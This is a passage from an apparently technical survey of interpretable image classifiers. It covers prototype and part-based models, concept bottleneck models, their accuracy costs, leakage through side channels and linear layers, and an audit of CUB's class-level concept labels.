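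The finished parts are still more consistent than ProtoPNet's. On the bird photographs, 62.3% of the parts marked the same body part from image to image, compared with 15.1% of ProtoPNet's prototypes on the same type of network. Despite the word "guarantee", the method is also limited, because it suits networks that average over locations. For a vision transformer, Tan and colleagues had to switch to averaged features, which gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for the transformer's usual output.

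Averaging makes the heat maps easier to interpret. Suppose a ProtoPNet prototype scores 2.4 on a bird's left wing and 2.3 on its right wing. The heat map highlights both wings, but ProtoPNet uses only the highest score, so the right wing contributes nothing to the prediction. In Tan and colleagues' maps, every location counts towards the total.

### What two matching patches have in common

Both methods show where the evidence is but not what it is. The viewer has to guess which property two matching patches share, as with the prototypes that Porta and colleagues used for segmentation.

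*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), by Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, adds an explanation to each prototype after training, based on properties such as colour, shape and texture. This keeps the original classifier, but the explanation plays no part in the prediction. The alternative is to build the words into the classifier itself.

### PEEB and editable descriptions

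Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, classify birds by comparing 12 body parts with 12 written descriptions. The part trees of Qu and Yatskar also describe parts in words, but PEEB locates each part in the picture first:

1. A detector that accepts text finds the region vector that best matches each part name, such as "throat" or "wings".
2. A text encoder turns the descriptions of each species' parts into vectors. GPT-4 wrote these descriptions in advance.
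3. For each species, PEEB takes the dot product of every region vector with the matching description vector. The sum of the 12 products is the score of the species.

The text doesn't include the species' name, so a person can add a species by describing it. The eastern bluebird isn't among the 200 species in CUB, and PEEB misclassified one as an indigo bunting, which is also blue. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 descriptions and changed those for the throat and wings to mention the bluebird's rusty red. The product for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and PEEB chose the new species without retraining. Its probability was only 4.5%, though it would be 0.5% if all 201 species were equally likely.

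Pham and colleagues tested whether the descriptions matter by swapping them at random between species. PEEB's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 0.9%. The accuracy of an earlier CLIP-based classifier, which combines descriptions with the species' name, fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%. Without the names, its accuracy was 5.9%, so it had relied mostly on the names and very little on the descriptions.

The swap shows that PEEB depends on the text, but the text may still be wrong. Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of 20 species and found that 45% were inaccurate. PEEB had trained on almost 300,000 photographs of nearly 11,000 species with descriptions of this kind, so it could have learned to match a wrong description to the right bird. Tests on species left out of training are more informative, because PEEB can't have learned such matches for them. It reached 41.7% in this kind of test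 on one standard division of CUB, so the descriptions must convey a good deal about how the birds look. Correcting some of the descriptions also raised accuracy by 10 points for the species concerned.

Hidden parts cause a different problem, because PEEB picks a region for all 12 parts whether or not they are visible. If a bird's legs are behind a branch, the description of the legs can still add to the score and so become part of the explanation.

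After further training on CUB, PEEB reached 88.8% accuracy, close to the 90.1% of the best ordinary classifier in the comparison. Without the large bird collection it reached 77.8%, so the extra data added 11 percentage points.

### Concept scores for objects and locations

PEEB needs a list of parts that every class shares, which works for birds and dogs but not for photographs of kitchens and streets. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a more general method in which a detector proposes objects and boxes that are too small, too large or nearly identical to others are discarded. A concept layer based on CLIP then scores the whole image and each cropped object for the same concepts, and a linear predictor receives the combined scores.

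There are several ways to combine a concept's scores from the whole image and its crops. Suppose "dog" scores 0.5 for the whole image and 0.6 and 0.4 for two crops. The maximum is 0.6, the sum is 1.5, and the count of non-zero scores is 3, including the one for the whole image. All three methods discard information about which object a score came from. If "red" and "car" both score high, the reader can't tell whether the car is red. Keeping a separate list of scores for each crop preserves that connection but makes the input several times longer, and it generally gave lower accuracy than the sum or the maximum.

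The largest gain came on COCOLogic, a new set of photographs whose ten classes follow logical rules about objects, such as "pair of pets" and "animal meets traffic". Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 68.8%. A bottleneck with as many active concepts but no crops reached 60.0%, so the extra concepts alone don't explain the improvement. The detector may explain much of it, because it had been trained on the COCO dataset, whose object labels define the ten classes. With SAM, a general-purpose model for finding objects, used instead, accuracy was 62.4%.

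*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) produces a map for every concept instead of scoring boxes. A linear layer, applied at each location, turns the image features into concept maps. A second module combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to give the concept scores, and a linear predictor turns those scores into a class. The map for a class is the sum of the concept maps, weighted by the predictor's weights for that class. During training, one loss term favours concise maps.

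Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes and outlines for 18 attributes, and compared them with those of CSS, an earlier bottleneck based on CLIP:

| Measure on RIVAL-10 | CSS | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Concept accuracy | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| IoU of concept map and outline | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of the map inside the outline | 39.3% | 44.6% |

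The paper reports better localisation for SL-CBM, but this depends on the measure. SL-CBM's maps extend less beyond the concept but probably miss more of it, and over half of the marked area still lies outside the concept. For whole classes, the IoU was below 0.2% for every model. That calculation may contain an error, because the printed class map for a plane does cover the plane.

The concept scores also depend on the summary of the whole image, so a concept can score high for reasons that its map doesn't show. By contrast, the maps in the decomposition by Tan and colleagues add up exactly to the class score. But SL-CBM's concept scores do seem to match their names better than those of competing models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values on CUB, SL-CBM made fewer mistakes, while CSS and another bottleneck made more.

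### Naming and outlining parts with multimodal models

A large multimodal model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could in principle name an object's parts, outline them and identify the object from them. *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this. Its core test set has 1,068 images covering 534 kinds of object and 862 kinds of part. Many of the parts are specialised, such as the spraying rig of an agricultural plane.

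In the three types of question, a model has to identify the visible parts of an object, compare them with the parts of another object, or reason between parts and whole, naming either the parts or the object first. For each question, it chooses among five answers and outlines the parts it has named. To make the wrong answers hard to rule out, Blume and colleagues create them by adding, removing or replacing items in the correct list of parts, preferring parts that often occur together.

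They tested three existing models that can draw outlines, along with their own, PLUM, which also uses its earlier outlines when drawing the next one. They then trained all four on part data. The first column of figures is the average IoU over all part outlines, and the others are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Part outlines | List of parts | Object, after naming parts | Object, named first |
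|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 5.9 | 21.9 | 65.4 | 58.0 |
| PixelLM-13B | 6.8 | 35.0 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| GLaMM | 5.3 | 48.6 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| PLUM | 14.5 | 60.2 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| LISA-13B, trained on parts | 33.6 | 30.7 | 68.8 | 61.3 |
| PixelLM-13B, trained on parts | 36.8 | 16.5 | 49.9 | 36.0 |
| GLaMM, trained on parts | 36.6 | 30.1 | 56.3 | 43.6 |
| PLUM, trained on parts | 36.2 | 42.1 | 60.0 | 51.2 |

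Guessing would give 20% in the last three columns. Training on parts greatly improved the outlines but made every model except LISA worse at choosing the correct list, so outlining a part and detecting that it is present are evidently different skills. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what current multimodal models can do.

Every model recognised the object more often after naming its parts. Blume and colleagues take this as a sign that parts and objects are useful to predict together. But the test itself may have helped. The wrong lists of parts are variations on the right one, so even a randomly chosen list contains about three quarters of the correct parts. Picking "wings, propeller, spraying rig" from such lists gives the model a strong hint about the object. The model also still has access to the image when it names the object, so its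 answer need not depend on the parts it listed, as it would in a bottleneck.

### Whether the highlighted pixels produced the score

A heat map of deep features shows the position of a feature vector, but in a deep convolutional network each vector depends on an area much larger than the pixels at that position. In a vision transformer, self-attention mixes information from all patches, so a vector located on a bird's beak can also describe the feet or the background. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the brightest 5%, without checking which pixels determined the score.

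In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing only pixels outside the box. They searched for small changes that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. The score fell in all four prototype models they tried, by 75% in one example, so it did not depend only on the box. In some images the box also moved. By most of their measures, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable.

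Because such a search finds the worst case, it shows that pixels outside the highlighted region can affect the score, but it doesn't measure how much they do in ordinary photographs. To reduce this effect, Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training images. Together these steps made the scores more stable in all four models but increased training time by about 40%.

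Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured the dependence more directly in vision transformers. They processed each highlighted region alone, with all other patches removed, and then classified the bird from these separate regions. Because the models had never seen isolated regions, they also retrained the last layers under the same conditions:

| Model | Accuracy on CUB | Regions processed alone | After retraining |
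|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The retraining is an important control because it tests whether the regions contain enough information to identify the species. PDiscoFormer, which divides the bird into a fixed set of discovered parts, recovered most of its accuracy, so its regions contain nearly enough, even though the original model also used the rest of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT did not recover, so their small regions probably can't support the predictions that the explanations attribute to them.

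Tomczyk and colleagues also erased the highlighted part and left the rest of the image unchanged. Across the five part-based and prototype models, between 62% and 108% of the evidence attributed to the part remained, depending on the model and on whether they filled the gap with a plain colour, blur or noise. An explanation could therefore attribute almost as much evidence to a bird's head after the head had been erased.

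Their own model, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by design. It divides the object into six parts and processes each part and each of the 15 possible pairs separately, so the term for each one cannot include information from elsewhere. The class score is the exact sum of these terms. On CUB, the model reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for a version with full attention. The contribution credited to a part also predicted the actual effect of removing it, with a correlation of 0.94, while no other model exceeded 0.34.

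IsoPartFormer doesn't name parts or identify which property of a part mattered. PEEB does both, but its region vectors come from a vision transformer that processes the whole photograph, so its match for a "brick-red throat" could partly depend on the colour of the breast. Tomczyk and colleagues did not test PEEB.

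## What a concept bottleneck costs in accuracy

A bottleneck of named concepts can reduce accuracy much more than processing parts separately did in IsoPartFormer. In the studies below, models with such a bottleneck score 0 to 18 points lower than an ordinary classifier on the same backbone (the pretrained network that supplies the features). A gap can arise because the vocabulary lacks something the task needs, the concept scores are wrong, or the label predictor is too simple to combine them.

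### Missing concepts

Suppose a test set has 25 photographs of each of four species, and the concept scores are hard and always correct:

| Species | Hooked beak | Red plumage | Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet macaw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green-winged macaw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Northern cardinal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mallard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two macaws have the same concept vector, so every label predictor, however complex, gives all 50 macaws the same label and gets 25 of them wrong. The best possible accuracy is 75%. In general it is

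Σ max P(c, y),

where P(c, y) is the share of images with the concept vector c and the class y, the maximum is over the classes, and the sum is over the concept vectors. If 40 of the 50 macaws were scarlet, the limit would rise to 90%, but the best classifier would never recognise a green-winged macaw. Adding the concept "yellow wing band" raises the limit to 100% in both cases.

A predictor that uses soft concept scores can exceed the highest accuracy possible with the true concept values. If scarlet macaws usually score 0.95 for "red plumage" and green-winged macaws 0.90, the predictor can tell them apart even though both birds are red. Accuracy above this limit is therefore a sign of leakage.

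In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) turned trained networks into CBMs, using concept detectors that they had mostly trained on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny pictures, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts from Broden. They suspect that these concepts are too general for such fine distinctions. With 527 concepts from ConceptNet, accuracy was 60.0%, which fits that explanation, but they also computed the concept scores differently, using CLIP's text encoder instead of example images.

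A short list of concepts can be enough for a simple task. Eight clinical concepts gave an AUC of 0.947 for separating benign from malignant skin lesions, compared with 0.963 for the original network.

### Wrong concept scores

The bird experiment by Koh and colleagues nearly isolates the effect of wrong concept scores on accuracy. Its class-level labels give every photograph of a species the same concept vector. If no two species share a vector, even a linear predictor could reach 100% accuracy from correct scores. For a photograph with concept scores c, the predictor could give each species y the total 2c_y · c − ‖c_y‖², where c_y is the species' concept vector. This total is highest for the species whose vector is closest to c.

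These were their results in 2020. For the knee X-rays, the root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical distance from the true value, so lower is better in every column:

| Model | Species, error | Bird concepts, error | Knee grade, RMSE | Knee concepts, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
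| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 16.2% | | 0.425 | |

With 112 concepts, a concept error of 3.4% means almost four wrong scores per photograph. The joint model makes nearly as many mistakes, yet its species error is about four percentage points lower. Joint training can adjust the size of each score to help separate the species. The concept error doesn't measure these adjustments because it only counts scores on the wrong side of a cut-off.

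On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, probably largely because the concept labels gave them extra information during training. An ordinary network trained to predict both the grade and the concepts also improved, with its error falling from 0.441 to 0.425. Compared with an ordinary network trained this way, the joint bottleneck is 3.7 points less accurate on birds and no worse on knee X-rays.

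Wrong concept scores don't always lower accuracy, because a label predictor can learn to compensate for them. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using artificial images of single objects in 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture. They trained one set of concept detectors on abstract patterns, and these got only 77% of the concept values right on the objects. A label predictor trained on their scores was still 100% accurate. When they replaced the predictor with the true rule, under which a red striped square must score high for "red", "striped" and "square", accuracy fell to 21%.

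The result was even more extreme for VLG-CBM, which gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO. Its classification accuracy was 100% with the learned predictor and 4% with the true rule, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Its concept accuracy was 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely finds any is usually right.

### Label predictors that are too simple

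A linear predictor can fail even if the concepts are complete and every score is correct. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use the "exclusive or" function as an example, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a model has to find cars with a broken headlight from the concepts "left headlight on" (c₁) and "right headlight on" (c₂). A car has a fault if exactly one of them is on. The linear score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b should be positive for a fault and negative otherwise:

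- Both off: b < 0
- Only the left on: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the right on: w₂ + b > 0
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must then be positive. This contradicts the fourth condition, so a linear predictor can get at most three of the four cases right.

Debot and Marra found the same limitation when models had to add two handwritten digits. The digits determine the sum, but a 4 is evidence for a sum of 9 only if the other digit is a 5. Linear predictors that used only the digit concepts were very inaccurate.

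A large non-linear network could learn such combinations but would be much harder to read. CHOQOLATE (September 2026), by Kazmierczak and colleagues, is a compromise that groups concepts into a few nodes, eight in the main experiments. Each node computes a Choquet integral, a weighted average that also includes pairs of concepts:

C(u) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)]

The uⱼ are concept scores between 0 and 1, and the second sum is over all pairs. The minimum is high only if both concepts score high, and the maximum is high if either does. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A second layer of the same kind turns the node values into class scores.

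For example, a node might have a weight of 0.5 on "muzzle", 0.3 on the minimum of "muzzle" and "tail", and 0.2 on their maximum. If "muzzle" scores 0.8 and "tail" 0.3, the node's value is 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.65. A concept's importance to the node is its own weight plus half the weight of each minimum or maximum that includes it, which is 0.75 for "muzzle" and 0.25 for "tail".

When every method was limited to eight nodes, CHOQOLATE recognised types of place in COCO photographs with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for the best competitor. On the 200 bird species, it reached 34.2%, compared with 35.8% for the best competitor. Its accuracy on birds is uncertain, however, because a separate test that reportedly used the same standard settings gives 54.6% for the same species. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, so we can't tell from it how much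 accuracy is lost by using only eight nodes.

The pairs of concepts apparently contribute little, since adding them to a version with normalised weights left accuracy on COCO essentially unchanged. Normalising the weights helped far more, raising accuracy from 56.9% to 64.9% in the version with pairs. The non-linear part is also large, because each node needs M² weights for M concepts, or about 51,000 for the 226 bird concepts and 100 million for a vocabulary of 10,000.

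CHOQOLATE can't solve the headlight problem with the two concepts alone either. Because the weights add up to 1, every class score is 0 when both headlights are off and 1 when both are on, so the classes tie. Its explanations also leave out negative evidence, such as the absence of ears in a picture of a car.

### Gaps on the same backbone

Predictors that use few concepts are easier to read but usually less accurate. To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues define the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, they rank the concepts by the absolute size of their contributions and count how many they need to reach 95% of the total. They average this count over images and classes. In the toy classifier from the beginning, the contributions to the macaw's score were 2.7, 1.6 and −0.2. Their absolute sizes total 4.5, and the two largest make up 96% of that,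 so the count is 2.

The following figures are accuracies with an NCC of 5 and averages over six levels from 5 to 30. M-CBM is their own model, trained on GPT-4.1's concept labels. All models for one dataset use the same backbone:

| Model | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average | Skin lesions, NCC 5 | Skin lesions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
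| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| VLG-CBM, changed to label every image for every concept | 69.1% | 72.3% | | | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

With five contributing concepts, M-CBM loses about 3 points of accuracy on birds, 4 on ImageNet and 7 on skin lesions. Label-free CBM loses more than 18 points on birds with the same number of concepts, but less than 6 when averaged over the six concept counts. Comparing the two models without accounting for the number of concepts would hide most of the difference between them.

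Gaps can be smaller still without a fixed limit on the number of concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested their CBM-Suite models with four backbones on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the vision-language model SigLIP supplied the concept scores for training, the models lost 0.4 to 1.2 points of accuracy compared with a linear classifier on the same features. With SAIL, another vision-language model, they lost 3.0 to 5.7 points. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, the loss with SAIL was almost 12 points (from 47.3% to 35.4%).

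### Side channels

A side channel restores accuracy by passing information from the image features directly to the label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train a concept bottleneck and freeze it. They then train a residual r, which adds its own totals to those of the label predictor f:

y = f(c) + r(z)

The residual is a linear function of the features z. It closes most of the gap:

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
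|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions from a second dataset, AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-100, the residual raises accuracy by 16 points, so it must change the predicted class for at least 16% of the images. In the toy example, the concepts gave the macaw 4.1 points and the cardinal 0.4. A residual that added 5 points to the cardinal would change the prediction to cardinal, and none of the concepts would explain the change.

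Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mainly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones unchanged, but they warn that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient. A person also can't change the residual by correcting concept scores. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), adding a linear residual slightly improved average performance but didn't significantly change how fast the models improved as concepts were corrected.

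Other side channels attach unnamed vectors to each concept or choose which of several learned rules to apply. To measure how much a model depends on a side channel, Debot and Marra replace the channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the image, such as an average over the training images. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. A score of 60% means the side channel determines the answer for 40% of the images. With 1,000 test images, the formula they use gives a margin of error of about 4 points at 95% confidence, not the 2 points they state.

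Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the concepts were sufficient and the predictor was flexible enough to do without the side channel. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is removed. The penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% at predicting whether a face in CelebA looks young. It also shifted weight from unnamed values to concepts such as "gray hair".

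The penalty can't help a linear predictor with a task like the headlights, where the side channel supplies combinations such as "left on and right off" that the predictor can't compute itself. On the digit sums, linear models were accurate only when they depended fully on the side channel, and those independent of it were very inaccurate. A model with a readable table of weights can therefore explain its predictions less well than a harder-to-read model that uses only concepts.

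### Two linear layers make one

Concept scores can also act as a hidden side channel. In many recent CBMs, a linear concept layer W_c turns the features z into concept scores, and a linear predictor W_f turns those into class totals:

y = W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the model is a linear classifier on the features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. The following example has two features, two concepts and two classes, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix. The first model has real concepts, and the second has random strings:

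| | "Hooked beak", "red plumage" | "gsankm", "qkfns" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept layer W_c | [1 1; 1 −1] | [1 2; 0 1] |
| Label predictor W_f | [1 1; 1.5 −1.5] | [2 −4; 0 3] |
| Product W_f W_c | [2 0; 0 3] | [2 0; 0 3] |
| Concept scores for z = (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Class totals | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) |

The concept scores differ, but the two models make the same prediction for every image. A concept bottleneck can match any ordinary linear classifier W if its concept layer preserves all the information in the features, because the label predictor can undo the concept layer and apply W.

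A layer with random weights is enough if it has as many concepts as there are features. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this and also bounded the error for smaller numbers. With k random concepts and d features, the expected squared error in reproducing a class total is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖².

Here w is the class's weight vector in the ordinary classifier, and λ is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. With 512 features, the bound falls by a quarter of its initial value for every 128 random concepts and reaches zero at 512.

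In practice, fewer concepts may be enough. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if the features vary along only m independent directions, m random concepts are enough to recover them exactly. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with random concepts approached that of the ordinary classifier as the number of concepts grew. Real vocabularies from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3 did only marginally better than equal numbers of random concepts.

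The explanations of a linear CBM can still be correct. If the "hooked beak" score measures hooked beaks, its contribution to the total is a correct account of the calculation. But the model's accuracy is no evidence that the score measures them. The argument also assumes that the label predictor is allowed to use every concept, because undoing the concept layer usually takes many non-zero weights. A sparse predictor is much less able to undo it.

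### The remedy in CBM-Suite

Tapli and colleagues add a hidden layer to the concept layer, with a function (ReLU) that sets negative values to zero, so the two stages no longer reduce to a single matrix. They trained both versions on the 100 ImageNet classes, with real concepts and with 2,500 random strings. The linear version reached more than 85% accuracy with either list, but the non-linear one lost about 25 points with random strings.

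The extra layer lowers accuracy with real concepts too, so they also train the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier that sees the features directly, a technique called distillation:

| Model with real concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier without concepts | 91.3% |
| Linear CBM | 88.0% |
| Linear CBM with distillation | 90.4% |
| Non-linear CBM | 82.3% |
| Non-linear CBM with distillation | 85.6% |

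The remedy makes accuracy more sensitive to the vocabulary but doesn't eliminate leakage. With random strings, accuracy falls by 25 points but is still roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. This may be because the concept layer learns to reproduce similarities between an image vector and the text vectors of the strings, which amount to thousands of arbitrary measurements of the image. A layer that reproduced them perfectly would pass on much of the information in the image vector. Part of the drop may occur because similarities to random strings are harder to learn. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models need further tests for leakage.

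CBM-Suite tests a vocabulary by taking the 100 highest concept scores for each image, turning them into probabilities with a softmax and computing their entropy. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61. With SAIL, entropy on the ImageNet images averaged 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for words from an article on Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

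Tapli and colleagues' figures don't support the clear separation they report across all the vision-language models they tried. With CLIP, GPT-3's concepts and the Roman law words had almost the same entropy (4.479 and 4.480). For bird images, the Roman law words even scored better than the annotated attributes (4.42 against 4.46). The measure seems useful with SAIL but would be misleading with CLIP, the model that most CBMs use.

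### Random words at equal sparsity

Sparsity alone doesn't prevent leakage if the concepts' training labels reveal the class. VLG-CBM's labels can do so because it searches for a concept only in images of the classes for which a language model suggested it. When De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with random words, the model was still nearly as accurate as the ordinary network, at an NCC of only 1.5. The random words had probably become species detectors, which is a risk with any concept tied to a single class.

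When every concept was searched for in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random words, though real words did slightly better at a low number of contributing concepts (NCC). M-CBM's real concepts did better than random words with three to five contributing concepts, but random words did about as well with ten or more. Accuracy at high NCC is therefore a poor measure of the vocabulary, and even at low NCC, random words did far better than chance.

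### Reporting the trade-off

Srivastava and colleagues proposed an earlier measure of sparsity, the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. It is simple to compute but too restrictive for tasks with few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 concepts, even though a class may need different concepts for different images. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which may be peeled or growing in a field. NCC allows a larger vocabulary because it counts the concepts used in each decision, but it leaves out the last 5% of the contributions, which can still decide a close prediction.

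The backbone affects accuracy as much as the number of concepts does. Tapli and colleagues report 92.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.1% for Label-free CBM, but they took the second figure from the Label-free CBM paper and used a newer backbone for their own model. On the 100 ImageNet classes, switching to that backbone raised the accuracy of a linear classifier without concepts from 91.3% to 96.6%. We therefore can't tell from the CIFAR-100 results which bottleneck is better.

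A fair report would give a concept bottleneck model's accuracy at a stated number of concepts per prediction, such as an NCC of 5, next to that of an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. The difference is the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. The report should also give the model's accuracy at the same NCC with random words in place of its concepts, to show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the choice of concepts.

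## Whether concept scores mean what their names say

Bottlenecks of random words can be nearly as accurate as bottlenecks of real concepts, so high accuracy doesn't show that a "curved beak" score measures beaks. Researchers have to test the scores directly. They mostly use CUB, a dataset of bird photographs labeled with each bird's attributes and the positions of its body parts.

### Leakage and grounding

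Leakage is information about the label that the concept names do not describe but that still reaches the label predictor, either through the concept scores or alongside them. A concept score is grounded if it depends on the image evidence a person would use to recognise the concept.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of four species, and a network gives every photograph of a species the same score. The scores are invented:

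| Species | Curved beak | Soft score for "curved beak" | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whimbrel | Yes | 0.95 | 1 |
| Curve-billed thrasher | Yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| Northern cardinal | No | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mallard | No | 0.05 | 0 |

Every soft score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The true values only separate two species from the other two, so species accuracy based on them alone is at most 50%. But a linear label predictor that uses the soft scores can give each species the total 2ms − m², where s is the image's score and m is the species' usual score. For an image with a score of 0.75, the totals are 0.52 for the whimbrel, 0.56 for the thrasher, 0.31 for the cardinal and 0.07 for the mallard. The thrasher has the highest total, so the predictor chooses it. The same rule identifies the other three species.

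The true value narrows four possible species to two, which is one bit of information. The soft score supplies two bits, so one bit is leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call this concepts-task leakage. They also measure interconcept leakage, in which the score for one concept reveals others, as when a "curved beak" score also indicates the colour of the legs.

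A leaky score can still be well grounded. A network may give a thrasher a lower score for "curved beak" than a whimbrel because it measured, from the beak alone, that the thrasher's beak curves less. Another network could recognise whimbrels by the mudflats behind them and always give them a hard score of 1 for "curved beak". That score contains no more information than the true value, but it isn't based on the beak.

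A poorly grounded concept score can still be correct. If a mallard's webbed feet are hidden under water, a network that recognises mallards can mark them as present. The explanation "this is a mallard because it has webbed feet" is then circular, because the network inferred the feet from the species.

### What the CUB labels can support

This circular inference scores well on CUB because the labels are class-level, so all images of a species have the same concept values. A model that recognises the species can infer those values and reach 100% concept accuracy without detecting any attribute. In an October 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues investigated how much of concept models' accuracy on CUB comes from such species cues.

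These class-level labels agree with the workers' answers for single photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that predicted concepts only from what each photograph shows would therefore match the class-level labels about that often. The CBM in the audit matched them 94.8% of the time, and part of the difference probably comes from recognising the species.

When the researchers kept only the answers that workers had marked as definite, agreement rose only from 82% to 84%, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the mismatch. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, a worker reported an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. The 82% figure is rough because only one worker described each photograph. Some workers also described a bird's body and tail when only its head was visible.

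Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' answers alone. The best of three types, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy. The reported accuracy of widely used concept models is more than 70%, so it must partly come from something other than these yes-or-no answers.

The extra information could be legitimate. An image model can measure how red a belly is, while the worker could only choose "red" or not. For this reason, and because the answers are noisy, the researchers treat 37% as the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling. The figure measures how much one untrained worker's answers reveal about the species. An ornithologist using the same 112 attributes could probably convey much more.

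### Concept embedding models

In an ordinary CBM, the label predictor receives one number per concept. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which date from 2022, give it a vector per concept to recover lost accuracy. From each image, a CEM computes two vectors for every concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with the usual score p between 0 and 1. The label predictor receives the mixture

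v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

In the audited CEM, each vector has 16 entries, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts, while a person sees only the 112 scores. Two birds can both score 1 for "curved beak" and still have very different vectors, because v⁺ also depends on the image.

To find out how much of the prediction the visible scores account for, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from different parts of the finished models:

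| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on hard scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, joint training | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, joint training | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-image labels, the CEM is 15 points more accurate than a linear probe on its concept scores. A linear probe on its vectors closes that gap, so linear probes can do the task, and the vectors must contain information that the scores lack. A user who reads only the scores can't see that information.

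The CBM also has a small gap, although it predicts the label only from its concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that part of this gap may come from training the label predictor together with the rest of the model, while they fitted the probe afterwards.

### Where the species information comes from

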